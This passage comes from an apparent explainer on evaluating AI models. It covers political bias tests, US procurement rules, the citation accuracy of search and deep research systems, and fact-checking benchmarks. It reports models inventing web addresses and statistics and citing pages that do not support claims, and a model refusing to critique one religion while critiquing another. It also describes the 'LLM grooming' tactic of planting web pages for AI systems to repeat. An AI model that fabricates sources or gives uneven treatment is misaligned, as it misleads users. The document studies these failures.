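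Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing a number of positions, k, and guaranteeing representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With four positions, a view held by a quarter of the public would qualify even if the evidence for it were weak. This rule gives small groups fair representation on abortion, but on climate change it could treat a popular error as a side that deserves equal approval.

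### Testing with mirrored requests

AI companies have mostly tested their models for political bias by using other models as judges. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The judge model checked for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, including the many unrelated to politics, showed any sign of political bias.

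Anthropic's test, from November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and rated its own as even-handed on 94% of the pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic also tested competitors' models and released its prompts, but each company still designed the test of its own models and chose the judge. Stray and colleagues criticize these company tests for considering only the American left–right divide and for not asking people to rate the answers.

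Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for subtler differences between answers to mirrored requests. They paired subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism, and asked models to argue for and against each. In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote a strong critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering to criticize particular laws and movements instead. A reader who saw only one answer might not notice any slant.

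The researchers scored models on sentiment consistency, which is how evenly a model frames the two subjects in a pair, and helpfulness consistency, which is how fully it answers. A model that hedges every answer can't do well on both. Only sentiment consistency compares the two sides directly. Helpfulness consistency, despite its name, is an average over single answers, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score about the same as one that partly helped both.

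They also trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to do better. For prompts about framing, a judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample and gave the highest balance score to answers midway between them. The software multiplied this score by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but evasive answer earned little. Other prompts rewarded helpfulness alone. About 500 prompts of each kind produced a large improvement:

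| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training and GPT-5.5 was the judge in the final test, so the model hadn't simply learned to satisfy one judge. But the training and the test used the same list of manipulative techniques, which gave the trained model an advantage over the others. In a separate test, the model also came closer after training to valuing the lives of people of different races and political views equally, which is some evidence that the effect extends further.

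Rewarding the midpoint is reasonable for a question about abortion. On climate change, the midpoint between an accurate answer and a false one is partly false, so a developer using this method would need to exclude settled factual questions from the training or score them differently.

### Standards written by experts

Editorial standards avoid this problem by setting different requirements for different kinds of question. Forum AI, an organization that evaluates models, developed such standards from interviews with experts in fields including journalism, law and intelligence analysis. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a flowchart that first sorts the prompt into a category. If the question is about what people should do, the answer must present the positions without steering the user. If the question contains a false premise, the model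 must correct it without overcorrecting. An answer fails if it treats strong and weak evidence as equal.

Forum AI's standards also count a faithful answer to "argue for this position" as neutral and a refusal as a failure. Phan and colleagues, by contrast, consider it manipulative for a model to adopt each prompt's framing uncritically. The same pair of one-sided essays could therefore pass Forum AI's test and do badly on theirs.

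Two experts independently applied the standards to about 160 answers to test whether the standards were clear. Their agreement on whether an answer was neutral was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Their agreement on whether a failed answer leaned left, right or neither way was 0.65, just below the study's minimum of 0.67. An automated judge matched the experts' final verdicts on neutrality well, scoring 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

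Agreement among experts shows they can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules are right. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another panel might have set different ones. They argue that companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, much as companies can't audit their own accounts. But Forum AI keeps its test questions secret to prevent developers from training for them, so outsiders can't fully check its results.

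### Rules that developers write

Developers' rules combine several of these definitions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to its models' behavior, tells them to take an objective point of view by default. On disputed subjects, they should describe significant views fairly but give each attention in proportion to its support. Anthropic's constitution, a similar document for Claude, calls for balanced information on contested questions and neutral wording. It also asks Claude not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but to state clear evidence plainly even when some people won't welcome it.

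Under either set of rules, a model should answer that humans cause climate change and should present more than one view on abortion. Questions that mix facts and values, such as whether a carbon tax is worth its cost, are harder. A model has to identify which part is settled before it can apply the right rule, and political opponents often disagree about that. Written rules at least let outsiders compare a model's answers with what its developer intended.

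### US rules on "woke AI"

The US government has set rules for the models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, contains two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

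The order's supporters have a reasonable case that a government should not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images. The order covers only federal purchases, and vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts, usually without revealing a model's parameters. Stray and colleagues' results also support the concern about slant, since the usual answers of four of the five models got more approval from the liberal side, though this doesn't show that the developers intended the slant.

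Critics doubt that the rules themselves are neutral. DEI is the order's only example of a dogma, and Schaul reports that Democrats feared the order would push AI to the right. The order's two principles, truth-seeking and neutrality, can also conflict, and the order doesn't rank them. If officials regarded mainstream climate science as partisan, they could use the neutrality principle to object to an answer that truth-seeking requires. Fisher and colleagues warn that government limits on AI companies' model outputs may violate the companies' right to free speech, although purchasing rules leave companies free to sell other models elsewhere.

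OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the December 11 guidance from the White House budget office, turned the order into contract requirements. It restated the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for more, including results from bias tests that use paired political prompts. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticized it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

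The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then spent months revising a standard contract clause. Its March draft required "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. The June draft removed that qualification, so contractors would have had to guarantee compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. The June draft also dropped the reference to DEI. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

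The final clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, is milder. It drops the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles," according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

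*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, as saying the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version was less open to political abuse than the drafts, but that officials could still use it to pressure a vendor.

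The order itself remains in force, and the Pentagon has kept the order's language. On October 20, the day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon told acquisition leaders in a memo that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the memo came with template contract language for enforcing the "Unbiased AI Principles", and that each part of the department can adapt this language to the risks of a particular purchase.

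## Does web search make the answers trustworthy?

Web search makes a language model's answers more accurate, but the links that come with an answer are a poor guide to whether it is correct. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and it got 71% right without web search. The same month, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, got 91% of SimpleQA's questions right using a version of Gemini 3. But the linked pages did not fully support 56% of those correct answers, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

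### From a question to a cited answer

Search-based answering is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, because the model draws on retrieved text as well as its training. The process has five steps, and each can go wrong. Most of the examples below come from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists at public broadcasters checked chatbots' answers about the news.

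1. Writing queries. The model decides whether to search and turns the question into one or more queries. If it doesn't search, or searches for the wrong thing, it falls back on old training data. In May 2025, Gemini told a Dutch broadcaster that the pope was Francis, who had died the month before, and cited no page.
2. Choosing pages. A search engine ranks the matching pages, and the system picks some of them. They may be outdated, satirical or false. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, relying on an article from 2006.
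3. Reading extracts. Pages are long, so the model often receives only the passages that look relevant. An extract can lose the sentence that qualified it, and the model can misread what remains. One AI Overview found the website that lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, then said there was no record of his induction.
4. Drafting. The model combines the extracts and may alter or add details. Perplexity turned a union leader's complaint about "savage pay cuts" into one about "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.
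5. Attaching citations. Some systems add links as they write, and others look for links to fit the finished sentences. Either way, a link can lead to the wrong page. Gemini credited Radio France with a claim about Elon Musk, but its link went to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper.

A deep research system repeats these steps many times and writes a long report. It usually divides the work among several agents, which are models with separate instructions and tasks. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents' roles in three leading open-source systems, though not every system has all of them.

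| Agent | Task | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Outlines the report | The outline leaves out an important question |
| Searcher | Finds pages and condenses them | The summary drops context or adds a claim |
| Researcher | Combines the summaries into notes with citations | The notes credit one page with another page's facts |
| Reporter | Writes a chapter from the notes | The chapter changes a claim but keeps its citation |
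| Orchestrator | Directs the others, then assembles and edits the report | A citation disappears or ends up on the wrong sentence |

Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone. An agent late in the process works mostly from other agents' summaries, so a claim that a searching agent made up can reach the final report with a real page cited for it.

### Does the cited page exist?

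For a citation to be useful, the cited page must exist, be about the right subject, and support the claim. Software can check that the page exists by requesting it, but checking the other two conditions requires reading it.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether the cited pages exist. They requested every web address that ten systems cited in response to 100 research questions. If an address didn't work, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the page as having gone offline, and if it didn't, they classed the address as invented. The table shows five of the ten systems.

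| System | Addresses checked | Dead | Of all addresses, invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may have existed and vanished before it copied them. Still, none of GPT-4o mini's dead addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that the model was making up addresses instead of copying them from search results. Most of OpenAI deep research's dead addresses, however, had once worked, as one would expect if it was retrieving pages from a slightly outdated index.

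Together, the two deep research systems invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models. But Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep research addresses, and OpenAI's system invented a smaller share than most of the ordinary models did, so long reports don't necessarily contain a larger share of invented links. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's system may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't inspect it.

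The share of dead links also varies by subject. In a larger test of three models on questions from 32 professional and academic fields, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

Invented addresses are also the easiest citation problem to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests web addresses and let them correct their own answers. The share of addresses confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10 to 20% of addresses, often because the site blocked automated visitors. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

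### Does the page support the claim?

A citation can mislead even when its link works. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) applied all three tests to 14 models. Each model searched the web and answered research questions with cited reports. Software then paired each sentence with its citation and retrieved the page, and another model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence's facts. Seven of the models appear below.

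| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only confirms that a linked page is on the right subject has therefore checked very little. With GPT-5.4, almost every link led to a page on the right subject, but the page failed to support the claim more than half the time. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.4.

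The scoring was strict, which may make the models look worse than they are. A claim failed if the cited page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant to cite. A correct statement also failed if the wrong page was attached, because the test measured whether the page supported the claim, not whether the claim was true. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand.

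Onweller and colleagues then varied how much searching two of the models could do. They capped the number of tool calls, meaning actions such as running a search, at seven levels from 2 to 150. Here is the share of citations that supported their claims at five of them:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
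| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The drop was 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude, an average of 42. At every level, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. The models kept finding suitable pages but seem to have mixed up which information came from which page. A deeper search may still be worthwhile because it can find facts that a shallow one misses, and a longer report may contain more supported claims in total. But each claim needs more checking, and the number of sources does not indicate the report's quality.

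### Where deep research goes wrong

Hirsch and colleagues (August 2026) looked for the agent responsible for each error. They ran the three open-source systems on 20 research requests and compared sentences each agent wrote with the material it had received. This distinguishes an agent that makes something up from one that repeats another agent's invention. It also distinguishes hallucinations from citation errors, which look the same to a reader. A hallucination is a sentence that the agent's material doesn't support. In a citation error, the material supports the sentence, but the agent relied on an uncited note, left out the citation or gave an incomplete one.

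Agents did best when they handled one document at a time. In AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, 3.8% of the extracts that searcher agents copied from single pages had a problem. When the searchers summarized all the results of a query together, 62.0% of the sampled sentences had one. The researcher agents, which also combined documents, made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences.

The cited pages supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. Most of AI-Q's errors were citation errors, and about 31% were hallucinations. Hallucinations accounted for 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit, which ran a small model in every role. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and cited a page that didn't contain it. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers can't open.

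The study attributes 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researchers, even though the researchers made mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because the orchestrator doesn't use every note, and partly because the study traces each error backward from the orchestrator and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. When both agents erred, the study attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

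Two simple fixes to AI-Q each raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70% on 50 requests. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so some of the gain could be chance. The automated judge also agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

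### The same request, ten times

A report with 80 citations can look like a complete survey of its subject. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research system the same cybersecurity request ten times in April 2026. The reports typically had about 5,300 words and 79 cited pages. For each pair of reports, the researchers calculated

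overlap = items that appear in both reports / different items that appear in either report

An overlap of 1 means the two lists are identical. The median overlap for cited pages was just over 0.01, so two reports with 79 citations each would share only one or two pages. The median for names of organizations, products, hacking groups and the like was 0.12, which is roughly 35 shared names for two reports with about 162 names each.

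Agreement was highest for countries and hacking groups, which come from fairly short lists, and close to zero for security products and techniques. After ten reports, new names were still appearing at almost the same rate. A single report on an open-ended subject is therefore more like a sample than a full survey. Running the request several times can broaden coverage, but checking independent pages is a better way to confirm a fact.

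The experiment covers only one system and one prompt. It can't show whether the reports differed because the system found different pages or used the same pages differently. Reports with different citations don't necessarily conflict, because many web pages can support the same claim.

### Google's AI Overviews

More than two billion people see Google's AI Overviews, while few request a deep research report. Google produces the overviews with a version of Gemini that works alongside its search ranking, and says that they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might".

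Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested this with 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a model to break the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages the Overview cited.

| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
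|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% |
| Support in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |
| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Conflicting statements | 1.4% |

About one claim in nine lacked proper support. One Overview said the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but a page it cited said the spacecraft would only loop around it.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower. The researchers couldn't read social media pages, and if all of those pages had supported the claims, the rate would be about 5.3%. Some accurate claims also looked unsupported because weather forecasts and school closings changed after Google wrote an Overview but before the researchers fetched the pages.

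The credibility of the cited sites had little to do with how faithfully the Overviews represented them. Those sites were more credible on average than the first page of search results as a whole, but less credible than the top three results. Nearly 30% of them didn't appear on the first page.

Overviews did much worse on difficult medical questions. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked about a child's bumped head, an Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages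 recommended.

Several differences help explain why this figure is so far from the one for trending searches:

- The medical questions averaged 44 words and were often complicated. Support was lower for the more complex ones.
- Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the Overview. Agnoli and colleagues checked the pages attached to the particular statement, which is closer to what a reader does.
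- The medical audit used a stricter automated judge. On a sample of 100 statements, it found support for 54%, while people found support for 67%. The 56.7% estimate corrects for this, which is why its margin is so wide.

The trending searches also included a few health questions, and the pages supported 94.8% of the claims in those answers. A short question about a health story in the news seems much safer than a long one about a patient's symptoms.

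Agnoli and colleagues also had a model grade the Overviews against criteria that physicians wrote for each question. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions, and the criteria were meant for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer. But for 2,065 Overviews, physicians named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those Overviews contained such a claim. In emergencies, 94.9% of Overviews referred the user to care with appropriate urgency.

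An Overview's medical accuracy and completeness had almost no relationship to how well its citations supported it. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%). Gemini may write much of an answer from memory and then find pages that roughly match it, though the audit couldn't test this.

The SimpleQA results fit that explanation. The AI company Oumi ran that test for *The New York Times* on Gemini 2 in October 2025 and on Gemini 3 in February 2026. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56%, so answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% of all answers to 40%. A model that knows more can give more correct answers without relying on the pages it links to.

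The Decoder reports that Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Those are reasonable objections to treating 91% as the accuracy of ordinary searches, but they don't explain why support fell, since both rounds used the same questions. Oumi's checking model also makes mistakes, and it is the same strict model that the medical audit used, so the 56% may be too high.

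### Chatbots and the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran its study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had produced them.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
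|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% figure includes missing sources, lack of context and opinions presented as facts, as well as inaccuracies. Journalists found significant inaccuracies in 20% of the answers, with little difference among the four assistants (18% to 22%). Gemini's poor overall result came mainly from its citations.

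The study's design may have made sourcing look somewhat worse than in everyday use. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which could lead a model to credit that broadcaster with information from elsewhere. The journalists also judged how AI products treated their own employers' work. On the other hand, the questions were ordinary ones that audiences had searched for, and the broadcasters removed the technical blocks that normally keep some assistants from accessing their articles.

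The assistants' answers to the BBC's questions improved. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. Unlike the later round, the earlier one used paid versions of some assistants, which should have helped them, but it also included more fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

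By the time the results came out in October 2025, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o in the free version of ChatGPT and Copilot had a new default mode, while free Gemini still used 2.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since released several newer models, so the study is a record of mid-2025 rather than a current ranking.

Reuters asked the companies for comment, but its report, carried by The Express Tribune (2025), includes only their earlier statements. Google had said it welcomes feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to reduce hallucinations. Perplexity's website claimed 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its deep research modes, but the complaint about sourcing is separate from factual accuracy.

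### When the web has few good pages

Even a system that represents its sources perfectly will repeat their errors. The risk is greatest in a data void, a subject with so few reliable pages that a search returns mostly poor or planted ones. A void can arise without anyone intending it, as when no newspaper covers a small town's election, but anyone with a website can then supply the answer. Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026) reports that self-published blog posts can manipulate Overviews and that a BBC podcast host did so.

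The best-known suspected case of large-scale planting is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers think they exist to get those claims into AI systems, a tactic the researchers call LLM grooming. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

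*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. The four chatbots tested repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that this lack of reliable coverage explained the references better than deliberate manipulation did. NewsGuard's higher rate may partly reflect its prompts, some of which imitated a user who believed the false claim or wanted to spread it.

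Both explanations can be true, since a planted page is most likely to be the top result when it has no competition. But they suggest different remedies. If planting is the main problem, developers can block the network's sites, although copies may appear elsewhere. If the void is the main problem, blocking those sites leaves other unreliable pages in the results, so somebody has to publish a reliable account.

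A chatbot can also say that it found no good source, but by 2025 that had become rare. EBU quotes NewsGuard's finding that in August 2024 chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about false claims in the news, and in August 2025 they declined none. Over the same year, they became nearly twice as likely to repeat the falsehoods. NewsGuard links the change to live web search, which gave the chatbots something to cite on almost any subject.

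## How well do models check claims, compared with search engines and people?

When people ask about a false news story, chatbots with web search now usually identify it as false. In a July 2026 test, they did so about three-quarters of the time and left fewer false stories unchallenged than ordinary search results did. Other tests of factual accuracy give error rates from below 10% to almost 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions researchers ask and what they count as an error.

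### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer may contain 19 true statements and one false one, so a single verdict on the whole answer hides a great deal. Automated checkers usually work in three steps instead:

1. A model splits the answer into single claims.
2. It searches for evidence about each claim.
3. It judges each claim against the evidence.

The approach goes back to research tools such as FActScore, from 2023, and SAFE, from 2024.

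The first step is difficult because some claims depend on the text around them. The answer "Virginia's deadline is October 23, but you can still register in person after that" contains two claims, and the second makes no sense alone. Before looking for evidence, the checker has to rewrite it, perhaps as "Virginians can register in person after October 23, 2026, for that year's general election". Dropping "in person" would make a true statement misleading.

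Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) used this method in *NewsBench* to test four models for Forum AI, whose experts wrote a flowchart for judging neutrality. First, a model lists everything in an answer that might be checkable. A filter then keeps only claims that make sense alone, are specific enough to verify, contain a single assertion and match what the answer said. An automated judge receives each claim along with the question, the full answer and its date, and can search the web. The judge needs the date because a claim such as "the pope is Francis" was true until April 2025.

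NewsBench's judge marks a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it, so an invented detail that no page contradicts can pass. Onweller and colleagues' citation test was stricter, because a claim failed if the cited page didn't mention it. This is one reason NewsBench finds few false claims while citation tests find many unsupported ones.

Checking claims one by one also misses omissions. States United found no errors in ChatGPT's answers in early 2026, but most of the answers about governor's races left out declared candidates.

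### From false claims to false answers

In May 2026, Wilde and colleagues gave each of four models with web search 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. About half the prompts came from Reddit and similar places. Experts and models wrote the rest, partly to probe the models' weak points, so the error rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

Even a low rate of false claims can spoil many answers. If each claim has an independent chance f of being false, and an answer contains n claims, then

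share of answers with at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For Claude Opus 4.7, f was 4.30% and n averaged 17.03, so the formula predicts 1 − 0.957^17.03, or about 53%. The observed share was 41.1%. The other models also did better than the formula predicts:

| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with a false claim, predicted | Answers with a false claim, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
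| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 11% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 30% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 53% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 50% | 42.9% |

The main reason is probably that errors cluster. A model that confuses two elections may get the date, the candidates and the result wrong in one answer, yet make no errors on an easier question. Suppose 100 answers contain ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are false. Errors spread at random would affect about 40 answers, but errors that came five to an answer would affect only ten.

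Differences in answer length also lower the observed figure, because a long answer with several errors counts as only one false answer. The false-claim rate is the average of each answer's percentage of false claims, so an error in a short answer has more weight than one in a long answer, which can inflate the prediction.

Answer length also affects the ranking. Claude had a higher rate of false claims than Grok, but a slightly smaller share of its answers contained one, because Grok made more claims per answer. GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer than Gemini and still had far fewer false ones, so brevity doesn't explain its lead.

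The model with the fewest false claims did not do best on NewsBench's other two measures:

| Model | Answers that passed as neutral | Direction of the failures | Source quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each one right | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each one right | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each one right | 74.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each one left | 73.7 |

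Claude cited the best sources but made a false claim in two of every five answers. The source score depends only on the type of source and whether a state controls it, so it doesn't measure whether the model represented the source correctly. The direction ratios cover only failures with a clear lean and don't measure how strong it was.

Forum AI has published its question categories and some of its neutrality principles, but the full flowcharts are proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the neutrality test or find out whether another reasonable set of rules would change the ranking.

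### When experts disagree about the facts

The experts who worked on NewsBench agreed less on whether a claim was false (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on neutrality (0.72). Most of the disagreement was over how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Many do, but experts can reasonably differ on whether the evidence covers most of them. Senior experts settled such disputes before the researchers tested the automated judge.

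The judge was more reliable when it confirmed claims than when it rejected them. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and other experts had called true. In 60% of these cases the judge was right or had found a real problem, such as an answer that said "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired when some remained. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of all the judge's rejections were correct or defensible.

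The judge's accuracy in the main results is hard to determine. Its scores on the test claims imply that it rejected about a quarter of the claims that the experts accepted, but it rejected less than 5% of each model's claims in the main results. The test claims were therefore probably much harder than usual.

The judge also ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was one of the four models it graded. A model may miss errors that it would make itself, although web search reduces this risk. GPT-5.5's lead is large, but a judge built on another company's model would make it more convincing. Claude (41.1%) and Grok (42.9%) are too close to rank, given how much the experts disagreed.

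Checking claims is even harder when models must choose among finer ratings. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. Each model had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's fact-checkers had given each claim. A model that called a mostly false claim false would have missed the rating but still given readers roughly the right idea. The models struggled, but did better when the researchers supplied selected evidence.

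### Chatbots against search engines

A chatbot's error rate is more informative when compared with a search engine's, because people who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* makes this comparison. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one asking neutrally whether the event had happened and the other assuming that it had.

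In June, for example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. The leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All the chatbots rejected the premise.

In mid-July 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions, and searched for them on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. A chatbot's answer counted as a debunking only if it opened with a correct response, analyzed the story accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of these was muddled, and one that did none was a complete failure. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

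Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but a pro-Russian video had imitated it. Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph, which many readers would never reach.

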